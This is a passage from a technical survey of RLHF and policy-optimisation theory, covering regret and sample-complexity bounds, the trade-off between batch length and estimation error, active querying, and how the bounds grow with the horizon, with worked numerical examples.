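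The K^(2/3) rate comes from the Borda objective more than from changing rewards. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) lets losses change adversarially and gives the learner only the total numerical loss of each trajectory. With known transitions and A actions, its policy-optimisation algorithm has regret of order H²√(SAK), up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. But an option's Borda score can depend on how it performs against poor options, so the learner has to keep showing poor options to find the winner. In the lower-bound construction of Tsuchiya and colleagues, showing poor options also sends the learner to bad states for much of the episode. They leave open the case of adversarial preferences between whole trajectories, so their bound doesn't apply to the usual comparison of two complete responses.

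### Policies that share parameters across states

All of these updates change the action probabilities in each state independently. Updates to a language model can't do this, because the same weights determine its behaviour for every prompt. An update that improves answers to mathematics questions may worsen answers to medical ones.

Li, Zhang and Jiang call this problem "contextual coupling". They study offline learning and assume that a pessimistic estimate of the action values is already available, so their results concern only the policy update. The learner can keep the error small in every state if the states are independent, but if they share parameters, it has to trade off error in some states against error in others. The errors should be weighted by how often the best policy visits each state, which is unknown.

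Even with good coverage, a policy can have zero average loss on the data but a positive average loss on the prompts that matter. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common in the data, and the learner's policy beats the comparison policy by 1 on the first kind but trails it by 1 on the second. Its average loss on the data is zero. If three-quarters of the prompts that matter are of the second kind, its average loss there is 0.5, even though no prompt is more than 1.5 times as common as in the data. Coverage limits how much a non-negative error can grow under such a shift, but the loss here is negative on the first kind of prompt, which cancels the positive loss on the second when averaged over the data.

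Li and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result by constructing two single-step problems that no learner can distinguish if its updates use only statistics of the data distribution. On at least one of the problems, the learner's average policy error stays above a fixed constant for any number of updates, even with unlimited data and exact action values.

Avoiding this result requires a further assumption about how well the network can carry out the update that the action values call for. Let Advₖ(s, a) be the advantage, which is the estimated value of action a minus the average value under the current policy. Exponential weights changes each log-probability by η times the advantage, up to a constant for each state. A network moves its parameters by ηvₖ instead, which changes the log-probability by about ηvₖ·∇log πₖ(a|s). The mismatch is

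errₖ = E[Advₖ(s, a) − vₖ·∇log πₖ(a|s)],

averaged over the states and actions of the comparison policy. With a suitably tuned η, Li and colleagues prove that the average policy error is at most

v_max √(2cD₁/K) + (1/K) Σₖ errₖ,

where v_max limits the length of vₖ and c measures how quickly the gradients of the log-probabilities change. Here K counts updates, and D₁ is averaged over the states that the comparison policy visits. The first term shrinks with more updates, as before. The second is the additional error from using a shared network, and it need not shrink.

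One way to keep this error small is to choose vₖ by least squares, so that vₖ·∇log πₖ predicts the advantages as well as possible on the data. Squared errors can't cancel, so good coverage of the comparison policy by the data now limits the error. If the best fit has a mean squared error of 0.01 and no state–action pair is more than four times as common under the comparison policy as in the data, the remaining error is of order √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. It is zero if the network can represent the advantages exactly, as when the policy and the action values are linear in the same features.

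Li and colleagues also propose an update that minimises the worst average error over all plausible reweightings of the data. Its remaining error is never larger than the least-squares guarantee, but the learner needs a reasonably accurate limit on the reweighting. When the data come from the comparison policy itself, the update essentially imitates that policy. In a small simulation of this case, it nearly matched the comparison policy's performance, while least squares levelled off at a worse policy.

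A learner that can collect new data can instead sample states from its current policy. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) analyse this case for numerical rewards in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*. They assume that whenever a policy is far from the best in its class, moving towards some other policy in the class would improve it. They also assume the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members' action probabilities. Classes of neural network policies generally do not satisfy this second assumption.

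Sherman and colleagues prove that, ignoring estimation errors, the gap to the best policy in the class shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2/7) after k updates with an entropy regulariser, the kind that exponential weights uses. With a Euclidean regulariser, which penalises squared changes in the probabilities, the rate is k^(−2/3). Halving the guaranteed gap takes about 11 times as many updates with the entropy regulariser and about three times as many with the Euclidean one, compared with four times for independent states. Neither rate depends on the number of states. Earlier theory requires the class to contain something close to each per-state update. Sherman and colleagues give a simple example in which their theorem guarantees convergence, while the earlier theory's error bound is more than ten times the largest possible loss.

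## How does batch length trade policy error against reward-model error?

So far the learner has changed its policy after every episode. Developers usually run each policy many times before they update it, and they refit the reward model less often still. Papers use "batch size" for several of these choices, so it helps to separate them:

- B, the batch length, is the number of episodes the learner plays with one policy.
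- M is the number of comparisons it collects for each refit of the reward model.
- T is the number of policy updates it makes against one reward model.

Suppose a developer collects M = 20,000 comparisons, fits a reward model and then makes T = 500 policy updates, each based on B = 64 new responses. The reward model scores the 32,000 responses from the update stage, so they need no human labels.

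### The cost of a longer batch

If each policy lasts B episodes, the learner makes only K/B updates. The exponential-weights bound then limits its error in one state, summed over updates, to log A/η + η(K/B)H²/8. Each policy counts B times, so we multiply by B and sum over the H steps:

policy error ≤ BH log A/η + ηKH³/8.

The overreaction term is the same as before, because there are fewer updates but each one applies to more episodes. The slow-adaptation term grows in proportion to B. In the earlier example with action values 3 and 2 and η = 0.1, the better action needed 50 updates to reach a probability of 99.3%. With B = 100, those 50 updates take 5,000 episodes.

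A learner with long batches should therefore take larger steps. The best step size is η = (1/H)√(8B log A/K), which grows as √B, and the bound becomes

H²√(BK log A/2).

For K = 10,000, H = 10 and A = 4, this gives the following values.

| Batch length B | Policy updates | Best step size η | Bound on average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0033 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.017 | 4.2 |
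| 100 | 100 | 0.033 | 8.3 |

The maximum return is 10, so the bound is uninformative once B exceeds about 144. Keeping the step size at 0.0033 when B = 100 would raise the bound to 42 per episode, five times its value at the best step size.

The bound is pessimistic if the reward model is fixed and the action values are exact, because the learner can then make up for a longer batch by taking much larger steps.

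### What a longer batch buys

Zhong and Zhang (2023) use long batches for a statistical reason. Their learner observes rewards, not preferences, but doesn't know the transitions. It estimates action values backwards from the last step. At each step it regresses the estimated value of the next state on d features of the current state and action, using all past episodes.

The target of this regression is an estimate from the same episodes. Standard concentration inequalities require a target that does not depend on the data, so the proof has to cover every value function the learner might have produced. If the learner always picked the action with the highest estimated value, the log-covering number would be of order d². Under exponential weights, the policy depends on the sum of all earlier estimates, so after K/B updates the log-covering number is of order d²K/B. With B = 1, it grows in proportion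 to K, and the regret bound is no better than the trivial HK.

Longer batches keep this class small. The width of the confidence set is of order H times the square root of the log-covering number, or Hd√(K/B). The elliptical potential lemma limits the total uncertainty to order H√(dK), so the estimation error is of order

H²d^(3/2)K/√B.

The reward-model error falls as the batch length B grows, while the policy error rises as √B. The table shows both errors for d = 10 and K = 100 million, averaged per episode and divided by H², with logarithms and constants set to one.

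| Batch length B | Policy updates | Policy error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 316,000 | 316 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The two errors balance at B = √(d³K), which is the batch length Zhong and Zhang choose. Their step size is (1/H)√(2B log A/K), and for K ≥ d³ the regret is

Õ(d^(3/4)H²K^(3/4)).

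For d = H = 10, with omitted factors set to one, this falls below HK after about 10 million episodes.

Long batches also make the learner slow to react. Zhong and Zhang let an adversary change the rewards between episodes and reveal each reward function afterwards. If the learner used only the reward from the first episode of each batch, the adversary could set that reward to zero and the learner would learn nothing. The learner therefore uses the average reward over the previous batch. Its policy is always one batch behind, but the small step size keeps consecutive policies similar. The delay adds terms of order BH and ηH³K, which do not change the rate.

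A reward model fitted to comparisons does not have the covering problem. Its regression targets are people's answers, which don't depend on the learner's value estimates, and a linear reward has d weights however often the policy changes. In this analysis, long batches help with estimating values under unknown transitions. The analysis gives no reason to hold a policy fixed while learning a reward, since a longer batch does not make each label more informative.

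### Refitting only when the data have changed

The learner can refit its reward model rarely even if it updates its policy after every episode. A common rule is to refit only when the determinant of the data matrix has doubled since the last refit. By the bound on this determinant in the proof of the elliptical potential lemma, the number of doublings over K comparisons is at most

d log₂(1 + KL²/(λd)).

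With d = 10 and λ = L² = 1, the learner refits at most 100 times in 10,000 episodes and 166 times in a million.

As long as the determinant has less than doubled, the uncertainty of any comparison under the old matrix is at most √2 times its uncertainty under the current one. Using an out-of-date reward estimate therefore raises the regret bound by at most a constant factor of √2, or about 41%.

Refits become rarer over time. With a single feature and a small λ, the determinant doubles when the number of equally informative comparisons doubles, so each interval between refits is about as long as all the earlier ones combined. M then grows with the dataset. Since the data matrix doesn't depend on people's answers, the learner can compute whether a refit is due before collecting them.

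### Returning to √K

Zhong and Zhang left open whether policy optimisation could reach √K regret in their setting. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* showed later in 2023 that it can, using an algorithm that updates the policy after every episode. The algorithm avoids long batches by removing what makes the policy class grow.

The reason is that learners usually clip estimated action values to the possible range, such as 0 to H. Without clipping, a policy based on the sum of a thousand linear functions of d features would need only d numbers, because the sum is also linear in those features. A sum of clipped functions can't be shortened this way, so the learner has to keep every term.

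Clipping matters only where data are sparse and estimates can be far off, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up phase. It ignores reward and explores until its estimates are accurate in nearly all reachable states. It then sets the value of the remaining states to zero and stops clipping. The exploration bonus would also complicate the sum if it changed in every episode, so the algorithm recomputes it only when the determinant doubles. The regret is of order d²H^(7/2)√(K log A), up to logarithmic factors.

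The better rate comes with much larger factors. For d = H = 10, with log A and other omitted factors set to one, this bound is below the K^(3/4) bound only after about 100 billion episodes. Cassel and Rosenberg (2024), in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization*, removed most of this disadvantage. They multiply the features of each state–action pair by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that is close to zero where the data are sparse. Poorly explored pairs then have small estimated values, which makes both clipping and the warm-up unnecessary. Their regret is

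Õ(√(H⁴d³K) + √(H⁵dK log A)).

The main term is 100 times smaller than the earlier bound when d = H = 10. It is still √(Hd) times larger than the lower bound for this setting, or 10 times in the example.

Their algorithm recomputes the coefficients whenever the determinant doubles at any of the H steps, and it resets the policy to uniform each time. The cost of these resets has a familiar form. With E resets, the learner pays for slow adaptation about E times, so its policy error is at most

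EH log A/η + ηKH³/8.

This is the bound for batches of length B, with B replaced by E. Since E is of order dH log K, the resets raise policy error by a factor of about √(dH log K), which explains the second term in the regret. But a batch length of √(d³K) raises policy error by a factor that grows as a power of K.

Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, extend the √K rate to general function classes. They prove that the class of policies grows only with the number of times the learner refits its action values, so the learner can make any number of policy updates against the same estimate without enlarging the class. Zhong and Zhang's earlier argument counted policy updates as well as refits.

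Refitting rarely is not enough by itself, however. If the learner estimates the action values of its current policy, each policy update makes the estimate more outdated. The estimate may then stop being optimistic, and Tan and colleagues find that their regret bound would grow in proportion to K. They instead estimate the action values of the best policy, which do not change. The learner refits only when the loss of its current estimate exceeds the lowest achievable loss by a set margin, which happens about dH log K times. Here d is the Bellman eluder dimension of the class. After each refit it resets the policy and takes steps that are √(dH log K) times larger than usual, to catch up faster. With N functions in the class, the regret is of order

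√(dH⁵K log A) + √(dH⁴K log N),

up to logarithms. A reward model does not go out of date in this way, because the true reward of a trajectory is the same whichever policy produced it.

Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, keep the class small more directly. After each update, they replace the new policy with a close match that has only p parameters, so the class never grows. They then compare two ways of collecting data:

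- With fresh data, the learner runs each policy for a long batch, estimates its action values from that batch alone, and discards the data. Reaching suboptimality ε takes about d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ trajectories.
- With reused data, it runs each policy once and keeps everything. This takes about (d⁴ + d²p)H⁴/ε² trajectories.

For d = H = 10, p = 100 and ε = 1, these formulas give a trillion trajectories with fresh data and 200 million with reused data. Halving ε multiplies the first number by 16 and the second by four. The fresh-data rate corresponds to regret of order K^(3/4), the same as Zhong and Zhang's, but for a different reason: here the learner needs long batches because it discards its old data.

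Both guarantees include an additional loss per episode from replacing the policy. Suppose the policy features can match every estimated action value to within 0.01, and the learner fits them exactly on a well-chosen set of state–action pairs. For H = 10 and p = 100, the bound of Lin and colleagues still allows an additional loss of 2.2 per episode. More updates do not remove this loss, so the rates matter only if the features are very expressive.

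### Many policy updates for each reward model

These results concern observed rewards. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse a learner that sees only comparisons and makes many policy updates between refits. Episodes end with probability 1 − γ at each step, so H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The reward is linear in d known features. The algorithm has nested loops, and each of its N outer phases works as follows:

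1. The learner runs its latest policy and records which features it visits. Together with the records from earlier phases, these show which states and actions it has explored well.
2. It collects M comparisons. One trajectory in each pair comes from an earlier policy, starting from a state and action that earlier policies reached. The other comes from a fixed baseline policy.
3. It fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus for any action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold u.
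4. It makes T policy updates while the reward model stays fixed. For each update it estimates action values with S steps of stochastic gradient descent, and each step uses two unlabelled trajectories.

The algorithm picks the new policy at random from the T policies from the inner loop. At the end, it returns a policy picked at random from those of all phases. The returned policy's suboptimality is at most the sum of the five terms shown here, which omit logarithms and, in the second row, a range factor.

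| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Action values that the features cannot represent | H√(A·ε_bias) |
| Too few policy updates | H/√T |
| Noisy estimates of action values | 2H³√(uN)/S^(1/4) |
| Too few comparisons | H²√(2κduN)/(cM)^(1/4) |
| Insufficient exploration | dH/(uN) |

In the first row, ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best linear fit to the action values, measured on states the best policy visits. It remains even with unlimited data. The constant c describes how informative comparisons with the baseline policy are.

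Policy error falls as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many updates. The error from too few comparisons falls only as M^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels per phase. The exponent is −1/4 because the proof first bounds the average error in the action values, which falls as M^(−1/2), and then takes another square root to convert this into a bound on the fitted weights.

Halving the exploration error requires doubling uN, which multiplies the comparison error by √2. To halve both errors, the learner needs 64 times as many comparisons in each phase.

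Du and colleagues use this analysis to explain why learning from human feedback needs so few labels. In each phase, the policy updates use about TS unlabelled trajectories, ignoring constants, while the reward model uses M labels. Errors from M and S shrink at the same rate, so the paper takes M and S to be about equal. Labels are then about 1/T of all samples, or 1% for T = 100. The paper connects this to 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which people labelled less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

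The basic explanation is convincing, because a fixed reward model can score any number of trajectories without further labels. The specific ratio 1/T is less secure. Equal exponents don't imply equal sample sizes, and in the bound the two errors are equal only if

M = κ²d²S/(4cH⁴).

Because c is below 1, setting d = 10, H = 5 and κ = 150 means M must be at least 900 times as large as S. For T = 100, the learner would then need more than four labels for every unlabelled trajectory in the inner loop. These are upper bounds, so real training may need far fewer labels, but the theorem does not prove that the ratio is 1/T.

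The result also assumes that comparisons with the baseline policy reveal information about every feature direction that the baseline's own trajectories contain. This fails if, for example, every response from the baseline and from some other policy contains exactly one worked example, although an untested direction like this can be harmless. The first error term vanishes if the transitions and rewards are linear in the features or if every state–action pair has its own feature. Otherwise it can be large, since it grows with the square root of the number of actions.

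Du and colleagues also prove a version for neural networks. The policy, the action values and the reward model are each two-layer networks of width m, and the learner trains only the first layer. The policy error again falls as T^(−1/2) and the comparison error as M^(−1/4). Fitting the reward network by gradient descent adds an error that falls as the inverse eighth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. The networks can't represent the true reward exactly, which adds an error of order m^(−1/16).

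Halving this last error requires a network about 65,000 times as wide. The bound also allows the network's predicted returns to range over an interval that grows as √m, so the corresponding κ grows exponentially in √m, and the number of labels grows as κ². The theorem therefore shows that the method works in principle with neural networks, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many labels they need.

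### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

In all these schemes, people label every comparison in the reward model's dataset. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the learner skip a comparison when it can already predict the label. They treat each response as a single action with a reward linear in d features. They also assume that the reward of any suboptimal response falls short of the best for its prompt by a gap of at least Δ.

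For each prompt, the learner draws one response at random and picks another that maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward. If its uncertainty about how the two compare is below a threshold, it plays the pair without asking for a comparison and leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the optimistic choice with a response drawn from its current policy, asks the person to compare the pair, and updates both the reward estimate and the policy. Each policy therefore lasts until the learner reaches a comparison it can't predict well, so the batch length varies.

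With a threshold of order Δ/√d, Ji and colleagues prove that the regret and the number of questions are at most

Õ(d²/Δ) and Õ(d²/Δ²).

Neither the number of questions nor the regret grows with the number of episodes, except possibly through logarithms. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of squared uncertainties to order d, so at most about d/(Δ/√d)² = d²/Δ² questions can have uncertainty above the threshold Δ/√d. When the learner doesn't ask, its estimate is accurate enough that the optimistic choice loses less than Δ. No response loses an amount between 0 and Δ, so this choice must be the best response, and regret arises only in rounds with questions. Over n such rounds the regret is of order d√n, which is d²/Δ when n = d²/Δ².

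For d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 queries and a regret of 1,000, with omitted factors set to one. If the threshold is zero, the learner makes queries in every episode and its regret is of order d√K, which is 10,000 after a million episodes. Wu and Sun's algorithm also makes queries only when uncertain, but without a gap, reducing the number of queries increases its regret.

The guarantee requires the learner to know Δ, and Ji and colleagues suggest searching over a grid of values when Δ is unknown. For language models, Δ may be tiny because two responses can be almost equally good. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of questions from 10,000 to 100 million. The bounds also treat κ as a constant. Including it makes the confidence set κ times wider, so the threshold must be κ times smaller and the number of questions grows by a factor of κ². Their regret also counts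 only the optimistic or policy-chosen response. The random response can lose a fixed amount in every episode, so the averaged regret defined earlier could still grow in proportion to K.

Ji and colleagues also tested a DPO version of their algorithm on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model, with about 62,000 comparisons. The algorithm trained on the human label when the model was uncertain which response people would prefer, and on the model's own prediction otherwise. It used about half as many human labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard benchmarks. The theoretical algorithm makes no update when it does not request a label, so its guarantee does not cover training on predicted labels. If the model is confident but wrong about a pair, the practical version reinforces the mistake without requesting the human label that could correct it.

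## How do the bounds grow with the horizon?

Many of the bounds so far contain a power of the horizon H. The kernel bound of Pavlovic and colleagues, for example, has terms with H^2.5 and H³. For a 500-token response with one action per token, even H² is 250,000. Part of this growth is only a matter of units, because longer episodes have larger returns when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The rest arises because errors build up along a trajectory and because the learner has to learn about many steps from a single label.

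### Do errors add or multiply?

Suppose a learner evaluates a fixed policy over H = 100 steps with a reward model that is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step. The policy visits the same states whichever reward the learner uses, so the errors add up and shift the policy's value by at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, out of a maximum return of 100.

An error in the transitions can do more damage, because it changes which states the policy reaches and so affects every later reward. Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the learner's estimate. The simulation lemma states that

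V̂(π) − V(π) = Σₕ E[r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + Σₛ′ (P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)].

The expectation is over the state and action at step h when π runs in the true environment, and V̂ₕ₊₁ is the estimated return from the next step onwards. The proof is similar to that of the performance-difference lemma and uses a run that switches from the true environment to the learner's model after h steps.

Now suppose the two sets of transition probabilities differ by at most 0.01 for any group of next states, which is an error of 0.01 in total variation distance. Since V̂ₕ₊₁ lies between 0 and H − h, the transition error at step h contributes at most 0.01 × (H − h). Over 100 steps, the total is at most 0.01 × (99 + 98 + … + 0) = 49.5. In general, a reward error ε_r and a transition error ε_P at each step shift the value by at most

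Hε_r + ε_P H(H − 1)/2.

The reward and transition errors therefore add rather than multiply. The H² appears because an early transition error can affect nearly H later rewards. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the bound for discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, or an effective horizon of 100, this bound limits the effect of the same reward error to 1 and of the same transition error to 99. The limit for the transition error is twice as large as before because the remaining return doesn't shrink towards the end of an episode.

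No environment reaches the upper bound of 49.5. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound for discounted rewards by tracking how the probability errors compound, and a similar argument works for a fixed horizon. A run in the true environment can be paired with a run in the learner's model so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.99 at each step, so they still agree after h steps with probability at least 0.99^h. The value then shifts by at most 36.6. It shifts by that much if the true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the learner's model has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. For a transition error of 0.1, the standard bound is 495, which exceeds the maximum return of 100, and the pairing argument gives 90.

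*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than 10 steps at a time. But one of the two factors of H comes from the size of the return. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that errors accumulate only linearly in the horizon, which is generally the best possible when learning from single transitions. The note attributes the poor reputation of long simulations to the one-step error, which can be far larger than the theory requires. For example, if an object moves to position 3.00 and the model predicts 3.01, the total variation distance is already 1, its maximum.

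If the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, the units no longer contribute. For this case, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's value by

ε_eval + min(1, Hε_sim),

where ε_eval is the average error in the final reward and ε_sim is the transition error per step. The reward error enters only once, however long the episode is. A language model's transitions are known exactly, so ε_sim is zero, and an error of 0.01 in the reward of every whole response shifts the value by at most 0.01. For language models, any further growth with H must come from learning the reward or optimising the policy.

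### One number for a whole trajectory

A learner that sees only the total reward of each trajectory has to work out which steps earned it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how much harder this makes learning. Their learner has a fixed dataset of n trajectories, each labeled with a number between 0 and H whose expected value is that trajectory's true return. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of how often the best policy takes that action in that state at that step to how often the data-collecting policy does.

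Their algorithm, OPAC, starts from a uniform policy and repeats two steps K times:

1. It chooses a per-step reward function and an action-value function together. The choice makes the current policy look as poor as possible compared with the actions in the data. Two penalties limit this pessimism, one for predicting the labels badly and one for action values that are inconsistent with the chosen rewards.
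2. It updates the policy by exponential weights, using these action values.

At the end, OPAC picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. The approach resembles APPO, which learns from comparisons. If the reward and value classes contain what the algorithm needs, the suboptimality is, up to logarithms, of order

H²√(C/n) + H²/√K.

The second term is the usual exponential-weights error, and the learner can reduce it without more labels. The first term comes from limited data. In the proof, the squared error of the fitted returns is of order H²/n, and the squared errors of the action values, summed over the H steps, are of order H³/n. These bounds hold for trajectories like those in the data, so the proof must then extend them to the best policy's trajectories.

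A direct transfer would multiply the squared error by the ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories. That ratio can be 2^H if the data policy picks between two actions at random. Ren and Xie instead replace this ratio with HC, using a lemma for quantities that are sums over steps. The result is √(HC × H³/n) = H²√(C/n). With enough policy updates, the learner needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories to reach suboptimality ε. For H = 10, C = 2 and ε = 1, that is 20,000 trajectories, leaving out constants and logarithms.

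Ren and Xie also prove that no learner can do better than order H²/√n in the worst case when each trajectory has a single numerical label. Their proof uses a chain of H steps with two actions at each step. The better action has reward (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has reward (1 − Δ)/2. The action doesn't affect the next state, so there is nothing to learn about transitions. Because the data also contain both actions equally often, C is at most 2. Each trajectory's label is H with probability equal to its return divided by H, and 0 otherwise.

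Such a label has a standard deviation of about H/2, while changing one action shifts its mean by only Δ. After n trajectories, the learner can't reliably identify the better action at a step if Δ is below about H/√n. If Δ is just below that level, the learner chooses the wrong action at a fixed fraction of the H steps and loses Δ each time, for a total loss of order H²/√n.

Ren and Xie compare the H⁴/ε² trajectories with a lower bound of H³/ε² that Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 for learners that see every step's reward. For H = 100 and ε = 1, these are 100 million and one million trajectories. They conclude that replacing H rewards with one label multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H. But the two bounds come from different worst cases. On the chain, a label for each step would have a standard deviation of only about 1/2, so the learner would lose about H/√n and need H²/ε²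 trajectories, fewer than with a single label by a factor of H².

The loss also depends on the kind of noise. If the label were the sum of H independent noisy rewards, its standard deviation would be about √H/2, and regression on the actions would reduce the loss on the chain to order H^(3/2)/√n. The lower bound instead uses the noisiest label the assumptions allow.

The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithms. The upper bound omits the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, and this logarithm can be large. The chain has 2^H candidates, one for each possible sequence of better actions, so the logarithm is of order H.

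### The same cost in online learning

A similar penalty appears when the learner collects its own data. In *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Lancewicki and Mansour prove an H²√(SAK) bound for known transitions and losses between 0 and 1 per step. The full bound also has a term of order H³√K, which is no larger than the first when SA is at least H². If the learner saw the loss of every step, the optimal rate would be H√(SAK). Seeing only the total thus multiplies regret by H, and the learner needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

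Lancewicki and Mansour replace the action values in exponential weights with U-values. The U-value of an action in a state at step h is the expected loss of the whole trajectory, given that the learner takes that action in that state at that step. It exceeds the action value by the expected loss before step h. This excess depends on the state but not on the action taken there, so it cancels in the performance-difference lemma. The learner can therefore estimate U-values from the observed total loss alone, without splitting it into steps, using the same kind of probability weighting as Tsuchiya and colleagues.

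The proof of the lower bound starts with a single state in which the learner faces a separate choice among A options at each of the H steps. If the learner sees only the sum of the losses, its regret over K episodes is at least of order H²√(AK), up to logarithmic factors. The construction extends to S states by sending the learner to a random state at the start of each episode and keeping it there. The learner spends about K/S episodes in each state, so the lower bound on total regret becomes about S × H²√(AK/S) = H²√(SAK).

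With unknown transitions, the upper bound is H³S√(AK) plus a term that does not grow with K. The best known rate with per-step losses is H²S√(AK). Neither is known to be optimal, so it is less clear in this case how much regret increases when the learner sees only total losses.

### When totals hide the steps

The bounds so far assume that the return is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory has value 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, such as a proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole. They show that, in their hardest case, an offline learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories to bring its expected suboptimality below 1/8, even with deterministic transitions and C at most 2. For H = 30, that is more than 268 million trajectories.

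For example, if each step has two actions and only one succeeds, a random trajectory gets all H steps right with probability 2^(−H). Every other trajectory is labeled 0, however many mistakes it contains. With a noiseless label for each step, a single trajectory would reveal every correct action. The coefficient C doesn't reflect this problem because it is computed one step at a time, and each correct action appears in half the data.

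The result depends on how good the data-collecting policy is. If it takes the correct action 95% of the time, about 21% of its 30-step trajectories succeed, so the labels are informative. A good starting model can therefore avoid the exponential growth at moderate horizons.

Ren and Xie identify a class of other outcomes for which a polynomial number of trajectories is enough. The number depends on two coefficients. One measures how well the outcome preserves differences between per-step reward functions, and the other measures how well action-value updates preserve them. In the example with random actions, the first coefficient is at least H × 2^(H−1), so the guarantee is necessarily useless there.

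The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of features even when the horizon is short and the return is a sum of rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a class of two-step problems with known transitions and rewards that depend on d features. A learner that observes the reward of each step needs about d²/ε² episodes for suboptimality ε, while one that observes only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in d to get within 0.1 of the best policy with probability 3/4.

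They prove this by showing that learning from the totals is as hard as finding the small region in which a ReLU neuron is positive. For example, let x be how closely the first action matches an unknown direction, minus a threshold. Suppose the first reward rises with x, with slope 1 when x is positive and 1/2 when x is negative, and the second reward falls with slope 1/2. The learner could tell from either reward alone how to adjust the action, but the sum of the two is constant whenever x is negative. If actions are unit vectors, d = 100 and the threshold is 1/2, fewer than four in a million random actions make x positive, so nearly all totals are identical.

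Chen, Jia and colleagues also prove a positive result for problems in which a single data distribution could cover all the candidate policies. They define the coverability C_cov as the smallest coverage coefficient that such a distribution could achieve. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, their optimistic algorithm needs about

C_cov dH³/ε²

episodes, where d now measures the size of the reward and value classes. This is about H times the number for a comparable algorithm with per-step rewards. One of the three factors of H arises because each round uses H episodes. In the hth of these, the learner follows its new policy for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy.

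The algorithm chooses the reward and action-value functions together. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example in which a learner that first fits a reward model, and only then applies optimism to the action values, can keep collecting uninformative trajectories however many episodes it runs.

A simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions, which include text generation, needs no separate reward model. It uses the identity that a step's reward equals the optimal value of the action taken minus the optimal value of the next state. The sum of these differences along a trajectory predicts its total reward, so the learner can fit action values directly to the totals. The algorithm's bound grows as H⁴/ε².

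### Comparisons instead of numbers

To learn from preferences, Ren and Xie replace the squared error in OPAC with the logistic loss and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The dataset now has n labelled pairs of trajectories. Their proof measures the variance of the reward error, which a constant shift doesn't affect. The suboptimality is of order

√(1 + 1/α) × [H²√(C/n) + √(cHC/n)] + H²/√K,

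where α and c depend on the link function over the possible range of returns.

The factor H² is the same as for numerical labels, but α also depends on the horizon. The Bradley–Terry model here multiplies returns by a fixed number γ before comparing them. For γ = 1, the factor √(1 + 1/α) grows exponentially with H and is about 210 at H = 10. Setting γ = 1/H keeps the comparisons uncertain and makes the factor about 3.2H, so the first term grows as H³. Ren and Xie's lower bound of H²/√n covers only numerical labels, so it does not show how much of this growth is unavoidable with preferences.

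Chen, Jia and colleagues avoid a hidden dependence of this kind by keeping all returns between 0 and 1. Their preference version compares each exploratory trajectory with one from the reference policy, and the number of comparisons it needs again grows as H³/ε². The omitted constant depends on how sharply people distinguish between returns, but not on H.

Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, analyses online learning for language models and compares two kinds of reward. A whole-response reward is a weighted sum of d features of the finished response. A token-level reward has d features for each token and a separate set of weights for each position, so the learner has to estimate dH weights. In each episode, the algorithm, PbPO, proceeds as follows:

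1. It takes the policy from the previous episode as the reference.
2. It finds an exploratory policy whose features differ from those of the reference in the most uncertain direction.
3. A person compares one response from each of these two policies.
4. The algorithm forms a confidence set of reward models that fit all comparisons so far. It then picks the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the reference, meaning the advantage under the least favourable reward model in the set.

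Step 4 is pessimistic, which is normally risky online because the learner may never try unfamiliar responses. Here the exploratory policy compensates. The pair in step 2 is at least as uncertain as the pair formed by the best policy and the reference, so the elliptical potential lemma limits the total loss. The regret bounds below omit logarithmic factors.

| Reward | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
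| Whole response | κd√K | d√K |
| Token level | κdH^(3/2)√K | dH√K |

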